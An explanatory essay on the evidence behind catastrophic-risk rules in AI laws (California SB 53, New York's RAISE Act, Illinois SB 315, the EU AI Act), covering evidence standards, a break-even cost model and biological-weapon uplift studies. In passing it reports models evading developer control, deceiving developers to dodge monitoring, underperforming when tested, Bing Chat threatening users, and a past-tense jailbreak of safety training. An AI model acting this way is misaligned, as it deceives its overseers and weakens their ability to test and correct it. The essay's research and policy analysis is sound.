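# The scientific basis for catastrophic-risk rules in AI safety laws

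## What laws on catastrophic AI risk require

Catastrophic-risk rules are legal duties imposed on developers of the most capable AI models to prevent rare but very large harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that does a billion dollars of damage. California enacted the first American law of this kind in September 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill. New York and Illinois followed with laws whose definitions match California's almost word for word. The European Union had already included comparable duties in its AI Act of 2024. The rules draw on a few methods: assessing a model before release, publishing a safety plan, keeping the ability to shut a model down, letting outsiders check the work, and telling the government when something goes wrong.

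### Models and terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so most laws use training compute as a stand-in. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), not operations per second. The three state laws set the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations. Further training by the developer on an existing model counts toward the total.

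California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies most of its duties only to "large" frontier developers. The law's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines these as developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish some basic facts about it, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not need a safety plan.

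A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others release models with open weights, which anyone can download. A developer can cut off access to a model on its own servers but cannot recall or switch off copies that others have downloaded, which limits what some of the legal methods can do.

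Researchers who study these dangers use threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a particular harm would come about, including who or what acts and with what capability. For a biological attack, the account might start with a small group that wants to cause mass deaths, follow the group as it obtains, grows and releases a pathogen, and identify the steps where an AI model's help would make a difference.

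### The harms

The state laws define catastrophic risk by the size of a harm and by the way it comes about, and a risk has to meet both conditions. The size is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident to which a frontier model materially contributes. The risk must also be foreseeable and material, and the incident must involve the model doing one of the following:

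- helping somebody, at the level of an expert, to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it
- evading the control of its developer or user

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if it involves both large-scale harm and at least one of three kinds of conduct. Secondary accounts sometimes get this wrong. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for example, lists the size of the harm and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives, which would make a model's escape from its developer's control a catastrophic risk even if nobody could get hurt. The statute excludes large-scale harm that comes about in other ways, such as through faulty medical advice. Read literally, the second kind of conduct also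 leaves out a cyberattack in which human criminals closely supervise the model, however much damage they do.

The third item is the legal version of what researchers call loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intentions in ways they cannot readily stop or correct.

All three state laws exclude the lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. They also exclude information that a person could get in substantially similar form from a public source other than an AI model of this kind. This last exclusion roughly corresponds to marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what people could already do with search engines, books and other tools. California and New York also specify that a fall in share value does not count as property damage.

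### The methods, law by law

Bills of this type change a good deal between introduction and signature, and New York's RAISE Act is the clearest case. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of models that pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would follow, and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The final text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) drops the prohibition and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes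 that earlier drafts also included third-party audits and whistleblower protections, which the final law omits. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a draft of SB 53 with yearly third-party audits from 2030, which the enacted law also omits.

| | California SB 1047 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
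| Status | Vetoed September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 2027 | Takes effect January 2027; plan and audit from 2028 | Act of 2024; Code is voluntary |
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ FLOP and at least $100 million of compute; some fine-tuned models | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | From 10²⁵ FLOP, or by designation |
| Risk assessment | Yes | Yes, by the developer's own plan | Yes, by the developer's own plan | Yes, by the developer's own plan | Yes, with model evaluation |
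| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the Code; a summary is enough |
| Full shutdown | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Independent checks | Yearly audit | Optional; developer discloses use | Optional; developer discloses use | Yearly audit | Outside evaluation under the Code, with exceptions |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by severity |
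| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Through a separate EU directive |

All three state laws centre on a safety plan, which they call a frontier AI framework. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one. The plan has to describe, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests models against them, what protections it applies when a model crosses a threshold, how it secures unreleased weights against theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models inside the company. The laws leave the substance to the developer. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that California prescribes no standards or methods for the plan but obliges the company to follow what it writes. A company that makes a material change to its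 plan must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. New York's wording is slightly more demanding, since the plan must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each one.

The three state laws address testing through the developer's plan. None requires a specific capability evaluation, meaning a test of whether a model can do something dangerous such as guide weapons work or break into computers. A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results before or when it releases a new frontier model. Neither California nor New York forbids the release of a model that does badly, unless the developer's own plan forbids it. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety protocols, cybersecurity and a means of shutdown in place before the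 main training run began. The EU's AI Act requires model evaluation directly, though the developer may carry it out itself.

Full shutdown means stopping a model's training and every running copy that its developer controls. Of the five, only SB 1047 required developers to build in this ability. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, critics called the requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

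Illinois is the only state whose law requires independent checks. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, assesses the company's internal controls and checks whether the company has done what the law and its own plan require, but need not test the model. The auditor reports any material departures from the law's requirements, and the company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report.

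The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The voluntary Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models explains in more detail how companies can meet these duties. Companies that sign it must use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already accepted as safe or they cannot find suitable experts.

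California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident. New York and the engrossed Illinois bill give them 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. All three shorten the limit to 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; unauthorised access to model weights or loss of control, if somebody is hurt or killed; and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A theft of model weights that injures nobody is therefore not reportable. Large developers must also send the state summaries, every three months by default, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

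SB 53 also bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for safety who report a specific and substantial danger to the public, and it requires large developers to give those employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, according to the legislature's official digest, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). Its penalties are smaller than those in SB 1047, under which fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

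In July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate voted to require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The tests would take place every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. The House version has no such requirement. On 6 December, Mendelsohn (2026) reported in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the two chambers were still negotiating, with the session due to end on 5 January 2027.

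The federal government has no comparable statute, but a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, has separate testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Agreement on methods, disagreement on scope

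The fullest comparison of these rules is *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. It compares nine texts: six state bills, including one from Michigan and an earlier Massachusetts bill; the safety and security chapter of the EU Code; the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that leading AI companies signed in Seoul in May 2024; and a proposal for legislation from the AI company Anthropic. All nine call on developers to write a safety plan, publish it at least in redacted or summary form, assess the risks of their models, and take measures to reduce them. Nearly all also require security for model weights. The texts agree less on other duties, and successive drafts have added and dropped mandatory outside evaluation in particular. No bill after SB 1047 has included the shutdown duty, and according to CSIS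 the EU's legislators never considered one.

The texts differ much more on which models and which harms they cover. The EU's strictest duties begin at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the American threshold of 10²⁶, and the European AI Office can also designate smaller models. According to public estimates from the research group Epoch AI in May 2026, only three models were above 10²⁶ operations and around fifteen were between the two thresholds. SB 1047 added a minimum training cost to its threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill partly because, he said, smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

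Every American bill in the comparison covers weapons of mass destruction and serious crimes or cyberattacks by a model with little human control. SB 53 was the first to add loss of control, and New York, Illinois and the earlier Massachusetts bill followed. The EU Code also covers societal risks such as large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Its severity threshold is far lower too, since a single death, a serious cybersecurity breach or serious environmental damage can count as a serious incident, whereas the American definitions start at mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

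The nine texts share authors, advisers and lobbyists, so their agreement on methods is much weaker evidence that the methods are sound than nine independent conclusions would be. CSIS attributes the convergence to the same people and companies taking part in several processes at once. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio publicly supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped lead another of the Code's groups and co-wrote the expert report that SB 53 draws on. State legislators coordinated with one another, and a handful of large developers commented on nearly everything. CSIS considers the result a minimum common denominator. The central method of SB 53 also came from the industry. According to the law's findings, the major developers had already adopted safety plans voluntarily, and the legislature made the plans mandatory because not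 every developer's reporting was consistent and sufficient.

The statutes also do not set out a threat model linking the harms they name, such as a weapon, an attack or an escape from control, to the plans, reports and audits they require. A safety plan reduces the danger of a biological attack only if developers can recognise a dangerous model, have protections that work against the people likely to misuse it, and apply those protections in time. Reports and audits rest on assumptions of their own. The statutes therefore leave open whether these methods follow from what is known about the harms.

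## When a rule follows from evidence

A law that names a harm and requires a precaution rests on a chain of claims about how the two connect. The chain has five links, and the rule follows from evidence only if there is good reason to believe all of them:

1. The harm can happen.
2. AI makes the harm more likely or larger.
3. The required method acts on some step of the path to the harm.
4. The method works when developers apply it.
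5. The rule reaches the right developers at a tolerable cost.

Evidence for one of these claims may be irrelevant to another. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers. He meant only to count the machines on the internet and tried to shut the program off, according to Bommasani, Singer and colleagues in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report that SB 53 draws on. Within a day the program had compromised 5 to 10% of those machines. This is strong evidence that software can spread beyond its author's control. But if a law required developers to train their models to refuse requests for such programs, the 1988 worm would not be evidence of whether users could get around those refusals. That has to be tested, and models have failed some of these tests. For example, researchers got past models'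 safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of research written with guidance from more than 100 experts.

Marginal risk is the risk that AI adds compared with existing technologies. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) recommends studying it for every type of AI harm.

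How much a model appears to add to a risk can depend on the baseline it is compared with. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay for the Knight Institute at Columbia University, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that free automated tools have found software flaws faster than people can for years. A language model adds much less to those tools than to a programmer working by hand. A new model may also add little to what last month's models could do, even if all of them together have added a great deal. The state laws avoid this last problem because they compare a model with public sources other than frontier models.

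### Kinds of evidence

Health policymakers grade studies with a formal system called GRADE. Bommasani (2025) observes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that AI policy has no system as mature, and no established process for forming scientific consensus like the one the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change provides for climate science. The United Nations has since created a scientific panel on AI. There is no official scale for grading evidence in AI policy, so the table ranks the available kinds roughly from strongest to weakest.

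| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Observed harm | That a harm happens, and how often if it is common | The frequency of a very rare harm, or whether it would have happened without AI |
| Controlled experiment | That a model or a safeguard changes performance on a given task | That the difference holds for real attackers over a whole attack |
| Laboratory demonstration | That a model can do something under set conditions | How often it will do so in use, or that a model which fails the test lacks the ability |
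| Simulation | What follows from stated assumptions, including events nobody has seen | That the assumptions are true |
| Analogy with other industries | How companies and regulators have behaved under similar incentives | That an AI model can cause a particular harm |
| Expert judgement | What informed people believe and where they disagree | A dependable probability for an event without precedent |

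For the harms in the state laws, the strongest kinds of evidence are often unavailable. Researchers cannot run a controlled trial of biological attacks, for example. Observation is also a poor guide to rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it was destroyed during its 1986 launch, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites those successes as one reason engineers neglected safety warnings.

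The most direct evidence on marginal risk comes from uplift studies, experiments that compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model. Each study covers a particular task and group of people. Experiments can also show whether a method works. In one that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained models to sound warm or empathetic, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the problem.

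Laboratory demonstrations are easier to obtain. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. This proves that the agent can find vulnerabilities, but a criminal using it would still have to break into a defended system. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends basing safety policy mainly on demonstrated capabilities, but adds that real-world barriers help determine whether a capability gives attackers an advantage. Reassuring test results are harder to interpret, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and in experiments some have performed below their ability when tested.

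Simulation works best where a tested theory connects common events to rare ones. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. AI researchers have no comparable theory. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

### The evidence dilemma

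Governments therefore have to decide about AI before the evidence is in. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or even harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* described the danger of waiting more strongly, saying that a sudden leap in capabilities might make it impossible to reduce the risk at all. The reports make no policy recommendations, so they do not resolve the dilemma.

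The dilemma does not apply equally to every risk. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. For risks that depend on future capabilities, the evidence consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Developers have some of the missing evidence, such as what went wrong during development and how their models did on internal tests, but they keep much of it private.

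One response is to make rules easy to change. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends adaptive governance, in which institutions act on the best available evidence, state what they are unsure of, monitor the results and revise their controls. This makes a bad rule less likely to stay in place, provided somebody revises it, but offers less protection against acting too late.

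Bommasani, Arora and colleagues propose a blueprint that would match possible developments, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, with candidate policy responses. People who disagree about when a capability will arrive could still agree on what to do if it does. The scheme depends on someone noticing in time that a development has occurred, which in turn depends on the quality of the tests.

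### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

The argument over how much evidence a rule needs intensified in 2024 with the fight over SB 1047. The participants disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, co-wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* with sixteen others, and Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor all belonged to the writing group of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

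Bommasani, Arora and colleagues start from the premise that scientists understand AI's risks poorly, and add that significant legislation passed without a clear understanding of those risks may do more harm than good. They conclude that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They define neither phrase, but they favour more transparency, reporting of harms after release and a registry of capable models, so they presumably do not count these as highly committal. They give no example of a law that did more harm than good because it lacked evidence.

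Kapoor and Narayanan give two examples. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, a US senator introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any information about bomb-making on the internet. The federal government also restricted the export of encryption software, arguing that encryption would help criminals. Courts and the executive branch eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

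In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not act on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, by deriving it from a theory, or by relying on personal judgement. Nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened, and nobody has a theory that gives its probability. Experts' personal judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The experts' median was 3%, compared with 0.38% among forecasters with strong records on other questions.

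A forecaster's good record on other questions does not show that their estimates of rare dangers are reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. With a standard scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that this forecaster is worse. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers throughout their career without anyone being able to detect it.

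Their last premise, a political one, is that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They conclude that governments should not use such estimates to justify restricting AI development, and should prefer policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for unique events are useful and can inform policy. A reader of the original essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their claim that restrictions would probably increase it. Their argument is also about extinction, whereas the state laws start at 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Computer worms have already caused billions of dollars in damage,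 so there is at least some history for estimating the risk of cyberattacks, though much less for estimating how much AI adds to it.

Casper and colleagues criticise the demand for evidence itself, arguing that the existing evidence is skewed, partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company patched the problems but never published a report on the causes. The evidence is also skewed towards what is easy to measure. Developers can easily find and train away a model's openly prejudiced statements, while subtler biases in its word associations persist and attract less attention. Much of the research also comes from the companies that regulation would affect, or from academics they have funded.

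Casper and colleagues argue that waiting does not correct the skew, because companies have reason not to look for dangers. Lawyers advise businesses not to write down dangers in documents that could later turn up in court. The investor Martin Casado has argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risks. Casper and colleagues answer that forecasts of future marginal risk will always be partly speculative, which would make Casado's condition very hard to meet for models that do not exist yet. They conclude that ignorance is a reason to pass rules that produce evidence, and list 15 such measures, including registration of models, risk assessments by developers and outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

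The skew may sometimes exaggerate danger rather than hide it. Bengio and colleagues note that tests before release often seem to overstate how useful a model is in practice, so better evidence might make some threats look smaller. Casper and colleagues also object that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies. The omission is a good reason to read the paper carefully, but it does not refute the argument.

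*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal requests and proposals concerning AI. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence than others, and those from universities, government bodies and civil society cited more research and law. This counts against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, at least through public comments. The study did not cover private lobbying or who paid for the research. *Regulating AI* (2026) reports that industry voices had disproportionate influence in state committees on AI.

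In a 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan call for stronger justification for measures that are precautionary, that restrict companies not directly responsible for the harm, or that bypass normal lawmaking. They would rather invest in resilience, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power grids defend their computers. But they count transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers as common ground with people who are more alarmed about AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they had already argued that reducing uncertainty should be a main goal of policy. This leaves a narrower disagreement, mostly over whether governments should restrict the development or release of models.

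### Tobacco, fossil fuels and evidence beyond observed harm

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues wrote the California Report for Governor Newsom, who requested it in the month he vetoed SB 1047. They accept a broader range of evidence than the veto's supporters did, including simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons as well as observed harm. They point out that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without seeing one explode. The example shows that observed harm is not the only good evidence, but AI is a much harder case. Physicists can predict the explosion from a well-tested theory, while AI developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave until they have trained it.

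They also draw on the history of two industries that concealed what they knew. By the 1950s, strong evidence linked smoking to lung cancer, including a 1954 study that found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the danger, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on the packet. In 1998 the four largest American tobacco companies signed a settlement with the states that cost the industry an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

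Oil companies behaved similarly. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute warned that rising carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. Later, ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63 to 83% accuracy, while the company told the public such projections were speculative. In this case, the early evidence came from models of damage that had mostly not happened yet.

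Casper and colleagues use the same history to argue that calls for more evidence can be a tactic for delay. They print three unattributed quotations and ask the reader to guess the source of each. One comes from testimony to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing SB 1047. The passages sound alike, but people also use much the same words when they ask for more evidence because there really is too little.

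The comparison has a more basic weakness, which is that tobacco and oil companies held strong evidence of harm and hid or denied it. Nobody has shown that AI companies hold comparable evidence for the catastrophes the laws describe, and some have voluntarily published worrying test results. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues caution that they do not mean to suggest that AI companies share the motives of the tobacco and oil industries. The cases were also chosen in hindsight from industries whose critics turned out to be right. The encryption controls would be a counterexample. The two histories do support a duty to disclose internal research and let outsiders check it, because a regulator cannot know in advance which companies are hiding something. They do not help decide whether a model can cause mass casualties.

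### Results and processes

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. New York's RAISE Act shifted from substantive to mainly process regulation when its final text dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

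A substantive rule, which demands a result, needs more evidence than a process rule because a mistake does more harm. Before a government keeps a useful model off the market, it should have good grounds to think that the harm is real and that the model adds to it. It also needs a reliable way to measure the risk, or it will stop the wrong models. If it wrongly blocks a model, the public loses the model's benefits. A mistaken reporting requirement wastes some staff time, but legislators can repeal it, and the reports may reveal the mistake. Casper and colleagues therefore accept that limited scientific understanding may be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules. They defend thresholds based on training compute on similar grounds.

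Process rules need less evidence about the danger than other rules do, but just as much evidence about whether the method works. Requiring safety plans and reports does not help if the plans are too vague to check and nobody reads the reports. Casper and colleagues recognise this and want outside scrutiny of the documents, including by courts. There is little evidence so far on whether process rules work. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that it was too early to assess in detail how the new laws in the EU, South Korea and California affect risk.

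Process rules can also be burdensome. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering models "practically negligible", which is plausible for a form but less so for a yearly audit or a test by outside experts. They argue that the burden is tolerable because the leading developers have already committed to the most demanding measures on the list, but this doesn't apply to a smaller company that has made no such commitment. A process rule can also become a rule about results. California requires companies to follow their own safety plans, so a company whose plan promises to withhold dangerous models must withhold them.

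### When a precaution pays

A hypothetical calculation makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose that a precaution costs $10 million a year and cuts the probability of a $1 billion loss by 30%. If the loss has a probability *p* of happening in any given year, the precaution saves 0.3 × *p* × $1 billion a year on average. This is more than $10 million only if *p* is above one in 30, or about 3.3% a year. In general, the break-even probability is

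*p* = *C* / (*r* × *L*)

where *C* is the yearly cost, *r* the proportion by which the precaution reduces the probability, and *L* the size of the loss. With the same cost and the same 30% reduction, the answer depends heavily on the loss:

| Size of the loss | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 33% (1 in 3) |
| $1 billion | 3.3% (1 in 30) |
| $10 billion | 0.33% (1 in 300) |
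| $100 billion | 0.033% (1 in 3,000) |
| $1 trillion | 0.0033% (1 in 30,000) |

All five links enter the formula. Whether the harm can happen and how much AI adds to it determine *p* and *L*. *r* depends on whether the method acts on the path to harm, whether it works in practice, and whether the rule reaches the right developers. Evidence about the method therefore matters as much as evidence about the threat. If the precaution cut the probability by 3% instead of 30%, the break-even point for a $1 billion loss would rise from 3.3% to 33%.

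Nobody can supply *p*. A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence, because even if the yearly probability were exactly 3.3%, there would be a 71% chance of ten years without a loss. The models also change so fast that ten years of records would mostly describe obsolete ones. Theory does not provide a figure, and expert opinion varies too widely to provide one. The highest and lowest quarters of the forecasts in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of at least 100, counting both groups of forecasters. Those forecasts were for extinction, but suppose that estimates for the $1 billion loss ranged as widely, from 0.1% to 10% a year. The precaution would then lose $9.7 million a year on average at the low end and gain $20 million at the high end.

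The problem gets worse as the loss *L* grows, because the break-even probability falls towards zero and almost any precaution seems worthwhile if the outcome is terrible enough. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. Yet a legislature cannot avoid the question by declining to estimate *p*, because if it rejects the precaution because of its cost, it is in effect assuming that *p* is below the break-even point.

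The same figures give some support to Casper and colleagues. Suppose a government thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. If it adopts the precaution, its expected gain is $5.15 million a year. If it could first find out which figure was right, it would adopt the precaution only if *p* was 10%, and its expected gain would rise to $10 million a year. A reporting rule that settled the question would therefore be worth up to $4.85 million a year. A rule that produced no information about *p* would be worth nothing on this account.

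## Evidence on AI and biological or chemical weapons

The state laws group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, but most experiments on whether AI helps people make weapons concern biology, especially viruses. Such weapons can almost certainly do harm on the scale the laws describe. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. A contagious virus could do far more damage because it spreads by itself after release. It is uncertain how much AI models add to the danger, and which users they would help.

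### The stages of an attack

An attack has five stages, and failure at any of them stops it.

| Stage | What the attacker has to do | How a model might help | Other obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Decide to cause mass casualties | Unclear; the experiments do not address it | Very few people want to |
| Choice of agent | Pick a pathogen or chemical | Explaining and comparing published research | Gaps in public knowledge |
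| Acquisition | Obtain the agent or the materials to make it | Identifying materials and suppliers | Checks by suppliers, cost |
| Production | Make enough of it in working form | Giving instructions and diagnosing mistakes | Practical skill, equipment, time |
| Release | Expose many people to it | Planning | Technical difficulty, detection by police |

A model's help matters most at the stage where people would otherwise fail. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of choosing a suitable agent and a 5% chance of producing it. Perfect advice on choosing an agent would raise the overall chance of success by only a ninth, while advice that raised the chance of production to 20% would quadruple it. Most of the experiments test knowledge and planning, which are easier to study than laboratory work.

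### Two early demonstrations

A California legislative committee's analysis cited two early demonstrations. In the first, in 2022, researchers took an AI model designed to discover drugs and made it search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. It generated 40,000 in six hours, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026). These were only designs, and an attacker would still have had to work out how to make one of the molecules, obtain the ingredients and produce a large quantity.

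The drug-design model was also a specialised tool, far smaller than the frontier models that the state laws cover. The demonstration therefore supports Governor Newsom's objection that small models can be dangerous more than it supports a rule based on training compute. However, general-purpose models may make such tools easier to use. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a study from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that AI agents could carry out the first steps of operating specialised biology software.

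The second demonstration was a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) describe how three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots, including GPT-4, how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four viruses, outlined how scientists make viruses from synthetic DNA, and pointed the groups to published laboratory instructions. They also said that some DNA suppliers do not screen orders, and suggested that people without laboratory skills could hire a contractor.

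The exercise involved no laboratory work and had no comparison group using only the internet. Because the instructions were already public, it cannot show how much the chatbots added to a search engine. Soice and colleagues call it a qualitative exercise rather than a rigorous experiment, and write that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic and that none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause one. Yet they conclude in the abstract that language models will make pandemic agents "widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified", a much stronger claim than an hour of questions can support.

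### The first controlled studies

Two studies in 2024 added the missing comparison with people who used only the internet. In a RAND study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 36 people with varying levels of expertise planned biological attacks, some using only the internet and others also using one of two language models. The differences in plan quality were small and not statistically significant. Compared with plans written without AI, those written with one model scored slightly lower and those written with the other slightly higher. The participants used public versions of the models, which refused some of their requests.

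OpenAI gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students written tasks about creating a biological threat. Some had only the internet, while others also had a research version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with the model scored an average of 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with the model scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

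These results were reassuring about the models of the time, but they were weak evidence that the models had no effect. A study with a few dozen people per group can miss a moderate benefit. Both studies also graded what people wrote, so they did not test whether anyone could have carried out the plans.

### Developers' trials and virology tests

Stronger models produced clearer results in planning exercises. In 2025 Anthropic ran trials in which novices planned how to acquire biological weapons with and without its models. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the trials showed a notable benefit from using the models, and that this contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections. They add that earlier uplift studies had very small samples, sometimes only eight to ten people.

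Bengio and colleagues report that several companies, not just Anthropic, added protections to new models in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This reasoning is precautionary. Failing to rule out a danger does not show that it exists, and the decision depended partly on how much uncertainty each company would accept.

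Some of the worry came from tests of expert knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test contains questions like those that arise when a laboratory experiment goes wrong. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities.

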